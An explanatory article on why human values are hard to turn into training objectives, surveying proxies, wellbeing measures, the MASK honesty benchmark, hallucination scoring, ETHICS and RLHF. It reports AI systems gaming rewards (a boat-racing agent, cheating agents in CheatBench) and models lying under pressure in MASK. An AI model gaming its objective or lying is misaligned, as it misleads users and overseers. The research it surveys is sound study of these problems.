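# The difficulty of specifying human values as trainable objectives

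## What the 2021 paper says is hard, and why

Specifying human values, a problem in machine learning (ML) and AI safety, means stating what people care about in a form that a training process can use. Engineers train most current AI systems rather than writing them rule by rule. A model produces an output, a formula or a second model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that its later outputs score better. This score is the training objective. It can be a loss, which training lowers, or a reward, which training raises. If two outputs get the same score, training favours neither, however much the engineers care about the difference.

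Suppose a company wants a video app to recommend things that viewers will be glad they watched. The app records minutes watched but not whether viewers were glad, so the engineers use minutes as the reward. A five-minute repair lesson that saves a viewer a plumber's bill earns 5, while forty minutes of clips that the same viewer later regrets watching earn 40, so training pushes the app toward the clips. Minutes watched is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the engineers use in place of the value they care about. People used proxies before there were computers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of schools, which use standardized tests as a proxy for learning even though students can learn to pass them without learning the material.

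*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) puts the choice of a trainable score for human values first among the technical problems of alignment. The paper divides safety research into four areas. Robustness is a system's ability to withstand rare events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring is the detection of misuse and unexpected behaviour. Alignment means building models that represent hard-to-specify human values and optimize them safely. Systemic safety uses ML to address problems in the surroundings of AI systems, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by institutions.

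The 2021 paper puts honesty mainly under monitoring rather than alignment, on the grounds that a model which asserts only what it believes gives its human overseers a more accurate picture of those beliefs. Hendrycks later moved honest AI to alignment in a post he co-wrote on the same problems.

The alignment chapter begins with the problem that companies will choose the goals of powerful systems, and some companies have lied about cigarettes, invaded privacy or cut corners on safety. Even a well-behaved economy roughly maximizes wealth, which the authors say stops tracking emotional wellbeing once people have enough money. They treat all this as a societal problem that comes before the technical ones. The technical problems would remain even for a company with ideal goals, because proxies for those goals are difficult to specify and optimize, can be brittle, and can lead to unintended consequences.

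### Wellbeing and the four problems

Specification means stating what one wants in a form that training can use. Getting a system to pursue the stated goal is a separate task. For wellbeing, the specification problem is deciding what to measure. No instrument directly measures how well a person's life is going, so somebody has to pick a substitute, such as people's own reports of how they feel.

Even with a perfect measure of wellbeing, optimizing for it would be hard. Short-term and long-term wellbeing often conflict. Training usually works in small steps that each improve the score a little, so it would tend to settle on quick pleasures. Scoring people's lives over years would avoid that, but then each test of the system would take years. People also predict their own wellbeing badly, and the gain from an improvement fades as they adapt to it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that knowing what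 is moral need not lead to moral action.

Brittleness becomes a problem when a system strongly optimizes an imperfect measure. Suppose engineers train a neural network to estimate wellbeing and reward a second system for raising the estimate. Wherever the network overestimates wellbeing, the second system can raise its score without making anyone better off. The authors give a real example from a boat-racing game, in which an AI agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. The problem persists. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents tasks with opportunities to cheat and measured overall cheating rates from 11% to 78%. Measures can also become outdated. A measure of wellbeing from 2021 may give no sensible answer about people who spend most of their day talking to compelling chatbots. The authors want philosophical work,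 which they call value clarification, to repair such faults.

An objective can have unintended consequences even when no one exploits a loophole in it. Some platforms maximized clicks as an approximation of enjoyment. According to the paper, this addicted many users and lowered their wellbeing, which was not a goal of the platforms or their software.

A perfect measure of human values would not solve the optimization problem. It would make brittleness much less of a problem, because a measure without errors leaves nothing to exploit, so progress on specification helps with other problems too. The problems also overlap. The paper uses platforms that chase clicks as an example of unintended consequences and, a few pages earlier, of bad specification.

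### The argument of section 4.1

The case for the difficulty of specification takes up one paragraph of the paper, and its steps do not have equal support.

The 2021 paper begins with an analogy to law. Legislators fill stacks of pages, yet people must still interpret the spirit of what they wrote. The analogy is fair on its main point, that length and care do not close the gap between a text and its purpose. It is less exact about how such gaps are handled, because law works when judges fill them, whereas a fixed score applies exactly as it stands. A language model that could read a written principle for its spirit might do what judges do, but the passage on law doesn't discuss this possibility.

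The 2021 paper says that happiness, good judgment, meaningful experiences and human autonomy are hard to define and measure. It mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it. For happiness it cites a book of moral philosophy, for good judgment a book that works toward a test of rational thinking, for meaningful experiences a Facebook announcement, and for autonomy nothing. The phrase "define and measure" also combines two difficulties. People may disagree about what wellbeing is. They may also agree that it is pleasure, say, and still have no tool to measure it, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes. Better instruments would help only with the second difficulty.

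The 2021 paper also claims that systems will optimize what is measurable. For a training process this is close to true by definition, because the algorithm needs a number at every step. But the paper's source for the claim is V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article on organizations, *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*. According to a summary by Martin, Ridgway found harm from single measures, multiple measures and composites of several measures. This finding matters more than the slogan the paper quotes, "what gets measured gets managed", because it suggests that adding more numbers to a bad objective may not fix it, although the evidence concerns human employees.

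The last step in the argument is that clicks and watch time leave out important values and also work against them. They plainly leave some out. The claim that they work against wellbeing is the only empirical one in the argument, and the evidence is contested. *Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2013), which the 2021 paper cites, measured how much people used the site, not what happens when engineers optimize for clicks. *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries* reports no large, uniform change in wellbeing as Facebook spread. The argument holds without this claim, because a proxy that ignores wellbeing is already a poor objective for anyone who wants wellbeing.

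Hendrycks and Steinhardt, two of the same authors, had given a further reason a year earlier in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the ETHICS dataset of moral scenarios. They and their coauthors wrote that human values contain countless preferences mixed with unarticulated and subconscious desires, and gave the example of King Midas, who got what he said and not what he meant. This difficulty comes from the person supplying the specification, who cannot write down a wish they do not know they have. The paper cites no evidence for the claim, but it is plausible. Someone may know which of two evenings was more pleasant without being able to explain why, so examples may carry information that a written list would miss.

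The ETHICS paper also cites firmer evidence. Researchers had proposed precise mathematical criteria for fair algorithms, but in 2017 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published a proof that some of these criteria conflict. Fairness remained hard to specify even after people had written good formulas for its parts, because no algorithm could in general satisfy all of them at once.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, have since put the difficulty in terms of information. Call the designer's true preferences over outcomes r\*, and call the proxy that the AI agent maximizes r̂. The designer can convey r\* only through some message: computer code, a written constitution, a set of human choices. If the message has a fixed length of k bits, then

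k ≥ I(r\*; r̂),

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true preferences. Under the paper's conditions a safe proxy must carry so many bits that no designer could practically supply them. The conditions are strong ones. The objective is fixed, it scores outcomes and never the actions that led to them, and the agent is extremely capable. A random or simple policy is safe in the same setting, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount even gives valuable results. The complexity of human preferences enters as a premise, so the theorem works out what that complexity would cost a designer and is no evidence that values really are so complex.

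### Value learning and its prospects

In response, Hendrycks and colleagues propose value learning, which means fitting a model of human values from data instead of writing the values out by hand. They want better approximations of values, which companies and policy makers could then give to AI systems as goals.

Several of the paper's research directions focus on wellbeing. Researchers could model what people find pleasant and how events affect their emotions, or redesign recommender systems to promote wellbeing instead of engagement. For justice, they could teach models the law, since models in legal settings will need to understand it. Models could also learn difficult goals by interacting with people, or learn the differing values of stakeholders. The authors also mention goals that many cultures might share, such as giving people the capabilities they need to live well.

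Two further directions treat human judgments as flawed data. One is to learn wellbeing functions that do not copy people's cognitive biases. The other is to train models to detect whether a moral case is clear-cut or highly contentious. The first runs into the specification problem again, because a researcher must be able to tell a bias from a value before removing it from the data. This is sometimes easy. A half-full cup and a half-empty one hold the same amount of water, so a model should not rate them differently. It is harder to tell whether caring more about a neighbour than about a stranger abroad is a bias or a moral view, and the paper offers no rule for deciding.

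An appendix grades each problem from 1 to 3 on importance, neglectedness and tractability. These are the grades for alignment, where proxy gaming and value clarification both belong to the problem of brittle proxies:

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Translating values into action | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Proxy gaming | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Value clarification | 2 | 3 | 1 |
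| Unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A 3 for importance means that substantial progress would directly reduce the risk of the more plausible permanent catastrophes. The 2 for neglectedness means that value learning got some attention at leading ML conferences, or that related problems got a lot. The 2 for tractability means that the authors expected reliable and continual progress; a 3 would have meant that a large research effort could make obvious, easy gains. They call the table a rough sketch and do not explain individual grades, but the grades show that in 2021 they expected research to make progress more readily on getting models to act on values than on learning those values.

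Hendrycks expanded on this in comments for Alignment Newsletter 167, a digest of alignment research. He wrote that even humans find it difficult to understand utilities, the numbers that express how good outcomes are for people. He argued that powerful optimizers will therefore need some superhuman level of skill at learning human values, though he did not know what level. If he is right, a model that matches the average person's judgment is not good enough, and people cannot fully verify a better one by checking whether it agrees with human judges.

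He also remarked that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward a person seems to be pursuing from their behaviour, had once been very popular but had become neglected, perhaps because progress was hard. The ETHICS paper had already passed it over in favour of deep learning on text, which covered a far broader set of preferences than other work that had learned preferences from scratch on motor tasks. Well-informed reviewers of the 2021 paper also disagreed about whether certain alignment problems were unimportant or the most critical of all.

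Hendrycks and his co-writer soon narrowed the target in the follow-up post, replacing value learning with "moral decision-making" and raising the neglectedness grade to 3. They wanted models of lasting goods, such as wellbeing, autonomy and friendship, and of moral factors such as special obligations, rather than models of task preferences, such as which of two book summaries a reader likes better. Task preferences may become irrelevant when the world changes. Because people like the output of smarter models, learning these preferences also tends to make a system more capable without making it safer. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) complained that the word "preferences" is so broad that it can end up encoding business goals.

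The post lists objections to this narrower target. One is that ethics is too unsettled to hand over to a machine, so researchers should model people's preferences instead of moral theories. Engineers would then avoid choosing a theory, but they would still have to decide whose preferences count and on which subjects.

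## Choosing a measure for wellbeing and for honesty

To train a system on a value, an engineer has to define the value and then find something observable that varies with it. Wellbeing is hard to define and to measure. Honesty has a fairly clear definition, but it depends on a model's beliefs, which nobody can observe directly.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

In philosophy, wellbeing is what is ultimately good for a person. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that wealth is not part of wellbeing because it is only good as a means to something else. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, are good for people whatever their attitude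 to them.

Each account suggests different data. A hedonist would frequently ask people how they feel, to track the intensity and duration by which the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham valued an experience. A desire theorist would look at what people choose, or ask them what they want. Someone who defines wellbeing as a list of goods would score each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* cites the psychologist Martin Seligman's list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

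These measures can disagree. If a novelist wants people to read her book after her death, and they do, then on a standard desire theory this is good for her, though no survey of her moods could record it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice that is difficult for hedonism, between eighty years of fulfilling human life and an oyster's life of faint pleasure that lasts as long as you like. If only total pleasure matters, a long enough oyster life is better, yet many people would still choose the human one. An engineer who adds up momentary pleasure ratings to get a reward has chosen a measure that ranks the long oyster life higher, probably without meaning to.

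A list of goods avoids this problem, but each good needs a weight. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubts that any theory will give us a way to compare such different goods, because so much depends on context. People make these comparisons in their own lives, for instance when they weigh a well-paid job against living near friends. But they don't all make them the same way, and a training objective has to combine the goods into one number.

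### Revealed, stated and idealized preferences

Preferences appeal to engineers because companies already have records of what people choose. Revealed preferences are inferred from behaviour, and stated preferences are what people report. Idealized preferences are what people would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) treats revealed and idealized preferences as different goals for an AI system, and there are objections to each kind.

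People's choices reflect impulse and error as well as what they want, so a system that learns only from those choices will learn the mistakes too. Economists have often distrusted stated preferences, because people's answers may not predict what they do and may reflect what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Idealized preferences, meaning what people would want if they were better informed and reasoning clearly, avoid both problems, but nobody can observe them. To estimate them, an engineer must decide what information to add and which reasoning counts as clear. Those decisions require some of the same judgment about what is good that the preferences were supposed to provide.

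*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction with AI systems. A high score for satisfying preferences may then mean that a system respected what its users wanted, or that it changed what they wanted. The objection applies well beyond social media, since *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the usual ways of training language models on human choices back to revealed preference theory in economics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that the field should stop treating preferences as basic.

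### Engagement against stated preferences

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared revealed and stated preferences. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US users of Twitter, now X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as retweets, replies and time spent on a tweet. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

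The researchers reported effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit for the typical spread of scores in the baseline. By convention, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium. The engagement ranking showed people tweets with more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility toward the opposing political side (0.24 SD), and readers felt worse about their political opponents afterwards (0.17 SD). Yet users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the baseline tweets overall (0.06 SD), though they preferred the baseline for political tweets (0.18 SD).

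So engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted to see, and barely useful overall. This is better evidence that clicks and watch time work against human values than the 2021 paper offered. But it only covers what people say they want to see, and a tweet someone wants to see may not benefit them.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. Compared with the engagement feed, the new selection had less anger, sadness, anxiety and political hostility, and more happiness. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the selection also included fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. The researchers largely avoided this drawback by breaking ties in favour of tweets without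 such hostility, but that added a value of their own to the ones users had stated. Nobody used the re-ranked feed, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of the tweets in the pool, so the experiment can't show how a platform would develop if it ranked this way.

A later study suggests that "revealed preference" is too coarse a term. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the stated values of 715 US users of X with the values in posts from accounts they followed. The available posts fitted the users' values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship), but the values the algorithm promoted had a slightly negative correlation with the users' own (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched people's values, while replies hardly did, perhaps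 because people also reply to argue. X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether this causes the mismatch, and their data on replies are sparse. Still, an engineer who combines reposts and angry replies into one measure of engagement may be counting complaints as requests for more.

### Predicting feelings and scoring flourishing

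Engineers could also predict how people will feel instead of measuring their behaviour. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), including Hendrycks and Steinhardt, tried this in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, which takes up the 2021 proposal to model what people find pleasant. They used silent videos about 14 seconds long. For one dataset of 61,046 videos, about 13 people per video marked which of 27 emotions they felt. For another, people compared pairs drawn from 26,670 of those videos and judged which video was more pleasant. The researchers then trained a network to score each video so that the more pleasant one in a pair scored higher.

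The best model picked the more pleasant video in 86.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It put lists of three or four videos in the right order 44.6% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. When the researchers used only an obvious indicator, the joy that viewers reported, they predicted the more pleasant video 51% of the time, compared with 89.6% when they used all 27 emotions. Joy may have done so badly partly because the researchers considered how similar the emotional responses were when they chose the pairs.

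Mazeika and colleagues kept a pair of videos only if at least eight of nine workers agreed on the comparison. This gave them clean data but removed the contested comparisons, where wellbeing is hardest to specify. The ratings also cover only a few seconds of pleasure and cannot show whether a viewer is glad the next day. The researchers discourage using the annotations in deployed systems because their workers may not represent other cultures.

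More recent work aims at something broader than pleasure. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), a project directed by the organization Gloo, introduces a benchmark, or standard test, for how well AI models fit a many-sided picture of a good life. It defines flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good". Few people would object to that definition, but it doesn't specify the aspects or what makes each one good. A high score would show that a model fits the benchmark's picture. To find out whether the model's users live better, researchers would have to follow them, which brings back the problem of slow tests raised in the 2021 paper. Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), another paper on AI for human flourishing.

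### Honesty, truthfulness and accuracy

Honesty means asserting only what one believes. Truthfulness means asserting what is true, whatever one believes, and accuracy here means having true beliefs. Suppose a model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia. "Sydney" would be its honest answer, but a test that compares answers with facts would mark it wrong. The same test would pass a dishonest answer of "Canberra", given because the user seems to expect it.

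Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often present tests of this kind, such as TruthfulQA, as tests of honesty. Their own benchmark compares what a model states with what it believes. Because researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all, the paper uses a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say something else. The team asks the model a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no claims, adds two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, the team records that the model has no belief.

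They also give the model a prompt in which a false statement would be useful. One claim they test is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, which is true (it was 11.4%). The prompt might ask for a press statement for an official who has promised that poverty is nearly gone. A language model then identifies the position in each answer, and a program compares the positions. An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, but an evasive answer does not.

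Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2021 that researchers look for inconsistency in models, reasoning that an inconsistent model has asserted something it doesn't believe. MASK distinguishes dishonesty from ignorance, because a model that gives three different answers to a neutral question may not know the answer.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples in early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63% of them, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had the highest rate of honest answers, 47.6%; in its remaining cases, it either evaded the question or had no consistent belief. These models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the rates. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were much more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but scored lower on honesty (−0.60). This is partly because small models often have no consistent belief to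 contradict. The negative correlation is weaker without those cases, and it disappears on a stricter version of the test, with ten runs of each prompt. It is therefore safer to conclude that scale did not make models honest than that it made them lie more.

The measure has some support. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied earlier, its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. But MASK assumes that the neutral answer is sincere, so a model that told the same falsehood with and without pressure would be scored as honest but inaccurate. Some prompts also request text that could deceive a third party. One could reasonably call that helping someone else lie, which is bad but not quite the same as asserting something one doesn't believe.

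### Making it pay to say "I don't know"

When a model has no firm belief, a more common failure is to state a guess as if it were knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

Some of these errors start in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the paper's analysis predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.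 Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose to charge for errors. If p is the chance of being right and an error costs c points, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p) × c.

With a penalty of 3, a 60% guess averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. An 80% guess averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and the break-even point is 75%. A tester who wants answers only above a confidence t sets the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is 1 for t = 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The question should state the threshold so that a model can work out the penalty for an error.

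This corrects the incentive to guess, provided that the benchmarks developers care about use it. Somebody still has to choose the threshold t. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does, but a wrong drug dose does far more harm than a wrong film date. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to fit the penalty to every use, and they accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds.

The penalty does not make a model honest, because the grader checks answers against the facts, not against the model's beliefs. A model loses 3 points for an honest mistake, the same as for a deliberate falsehood. A model that is 95% sure of an answer and says "I don't know" gives up 0.8 points on average, but the grader cannot distinguish this from real ignorance. A model that gives the correct poverty rate on the test but misstates it in a press release loses no points unless somebody grades the press release.

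## Learning values from human judgments

Engineers who cannot write a formula for a value can ask people to judge examples and train a model to predict their judgments. The model learns only from the judgments in its training data, which depend on whom the engineers asked, what they asked and which answers they kept.

### Labelled scenarios

The ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has over 130,000 examples in five parts. In the justice part, a model judges whether someone has a reasonable ground for treating a person differently. In the part on deontology, the ethics of duties and rules, it judges, for instance, whether a teacher's duties include giving students feedback or cooking them dinner. For virtue ethics, it matches character traits to behaviour. For utilitarianism, it judges which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in them. For commonsense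 morality, it judges whether a narrator did something clearly wrong.

English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain supplied the examples. Most were paid crowdworkers, though the longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster behaved badly. Other workers relabelled the crowdworkers' examples, and the researchers dropped those with too little agreement. A short commonsense example needed the same label from four workers out of five, and a Reddit story needed at least 100 votes, with 95% in agreement. Like the filtered video comparisons, the dataset therefore leaves out most of the contested cases.

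For the pleasantness comparisons, the researchers trained a network U that gives each scenario a number. When people judged scenario s1 more pleasant than s2, the loss was

−log σ(U(s1) − U(s2)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ converts the gap between two scores into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that s1 is more pleasant. One trained network scored "I won $100,000" at 15.2 and "I won $101,101" at 11.5. The gap is 3.7, so the network gave the wrong order a probability of σ(3.7), or about 97.6%. With the correct label, this pair would have a loss of −log σ(−3.7), or about 3.7. The loss would be 0.69 if the scores were equal, and only 0.02 if they had the same gap in the right order. Training on this pair would push the scores strongly toward the right order, but someone would have to think of including it in the training data.

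The same network gave a half-full cup a score of 0.2 and a half-empty cup −1.7, and it scored the death of everyone on Earth higher than a severe car accident. The best model in 2020 averaged 71.0% on the ordinary ETHICS test and 47.9% on a harder version made of examples that two smaller models had gotten wrong. Guessing would have scored 24.2%. These figures are now out of date, since ETHICS scores tend to rise with general capability.

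A more lasting question is whether a model can tell when people disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 Reddit stories on which voters had split almost evenly, and checked whether models were less certain about these than about clear-cut ones. Given one story of each kind, the best model was less certain about the contested one 69% of the time (an AUROC of 69%), where guessing would give 50%. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) instead includes the disagreement in the data, pairing each of 32,000 anecdotes with the spread of verdicts a community gave, so a model can learn that opinion was divided.

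Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether the labels held in another culture by asking English-speaking workers in India to relabel the short commonsense examples. The workers' majority verdicts matched the original labels 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. The result is encouraging for simple cases, but it is weak evidence of how far the two countries agree on morality in general, because the researchers had already removed the examples that divided the first group of workers.

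A Japanese dataset shows how much disagreement this filtering can hide. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) followed the ETHICS method to build *JETHICS*, a set of about 78,000 examples. Agreement between workers, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.61 overall but only 0.18 for the wellbeing comparisons, which the researchers attributed to how subjective wellbeing is. After they excluded examples with split verdicts, GPT-4o got 93.4% of the wellbeing comparisons right, which shows that it could predict the answers on which a few people happened to agree. It averaged 71.3% across all parts of the dataset, and some of its mistakes concerned Japanese customs, such as whether one may sing a children's cartoon song at the end of a tearful graduation.

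### The objection to learning ethics from a crowd

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to the whole approach. Their main target is Delphi, a model that answers moral questions in free text, but they say many of their points also apply to ETHICS. They recall a contest, described by Francis Galton in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat morality the same way, because the average moral judgment can't be checked against a measurement, as the average guess could.

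The average judgment also tends to follow the majority. A model trained on judgments from parts of Europe could learn prejudice against Roma people, for example. Societies gave up slavery because some people argued against the accepted view, and a model that outputs the average gives people no way to argue back. The published version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), adds that such a model can at best reproduce the views of one population at one time. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) supports this with a finding that Delphi tends to mirror the moral principles of its annotators' demographic groups.

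Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, say that their model, Delphi, predicts people's moral judgments and that they do not necessarily endorse those judgments. They trained it on 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white Americans, and it matched 92.8% of the labels on examples it had not seen. Their method comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgments of many cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice must be able to correct those patterns. Jiang and colleagues agree and admit that a model trained only on crowd judgments will pick up the crowd's prejudices.

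This is a good defence of a model that works like an opinion survey. It is weaker once engineers use the predictions as a reward, because training then treats the crowd's judgments as correct. Principles can correct those judgments, but someone has to choose the principles. Talat and colleagues would rather leave moral decisions to people and build safety into machines directly, much as a seat belt protects a passenger without moral reasoning. That approach suits a narrow tool, but a chatbot that answers questions about almost anything needs some way to score its answers during training, and most developers have done this by asking people which answers they prefer.

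### Comparisons of outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward model fitted to human comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. About 900 answers were enough to teach the robot a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify with a hand-written reward.

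Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. They started by training GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written. Then they had the model produce several answers to the same prompt, and people ranked them. From these rankings they trained a reward model r to give the preferred answer a higher score. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y1 and a rejected answer y2, the loss was

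−log σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)).

This is the same loss used for ETHICS, applied to answers instead of scenarios. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that got higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The people ranking the answers agreed only about 73% of the time, so this data, unlike ETHICS, contains a lot of disagreement.

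When people disagree, the loss accounts for how many prefer each answer but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of benefit, and 40 people prefer B by 10 units. If each person chooses the answer they like better, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The loss is lowest when σ of the score gap equals 0.6, which gives A a lead of ln(60/40) = 0.41. Yet B is better on average by (40 × 10 − 60 × 1)/100 = 3.4 units. If the 40 people had preferred B by only 0.1 units, A would have been better on average, but the comparison data would have been the same.

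### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly wealthy students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. The paper proves that no algorithm can always recover the ranking of options by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

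They also prove that if every pair of answers is equally common in the data, the standard loss instead ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40. But A wins 60% of its comparisons overall, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A. Even though nobody ranks C first, removing it from the data would put A ahead.

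Borda count also gives raters who care about the result a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 supporters of A pretend to like B least, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

These problems do not arise when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the fitted ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that it could be dangerous to give full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, as an average does but a Borda count largely does not.

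They propose having the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that people disagree or were judging by different standards. The researchers tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward model was not told which was which. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the estimated variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower combined figure showed that the reward model was missing information that affected the raters' choices.

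The range can also be used to score answers more cautiously. The team collected pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom of its estimated range, the figure fell to 13.4% with the better version of their method, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. They did not train chatbots on these reward models. Their method also learns from comparisons, so it can reveal a disagreement but cannot generally measure how much each side has at stake. In the Pell Grant case, caution could even favour leaving the grants out, if mentioning them annoys someone.

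### Separating preferences from irrationality

People often fail to choose what is better for them, although the examples so far have assumed that they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer cannot identify these failures from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

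In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and expect him to win because of his confident manner. The two explanations give her opposite goals but predict the same move. More generally, someone who pursues a goal with certain faults behaves just like someone who pursues the opposite goal with the opposite faults. More observations of the same kind do not help, because both explanations fit all of them.

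Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest of the rival explanations, as scientists usually do, does not work here. The account with the opposite goal is about as simple as the true one, because it only adds two minus signs. One of the simplest accounts is that people are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. A realistic account would have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue at length that realistic accounts are more complex, but this is a conjecture.

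An observer needs an assumption about how wants and actions are related, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. The RLHF loss is based on one, that people choose the better answer most of the time and make random mistakes, more often when the answers are close. With that assumption, an engineer can infer a score from choices. But if people make the same mistake repeatedly, the reward model learns the mistake as a preference. People understand one another's wants and weaknesses, so they must share better assumptions. A model trained on a lot of human writing may have learned some of them, but the theorem implies that nobody can confirm this from behaviour alone.

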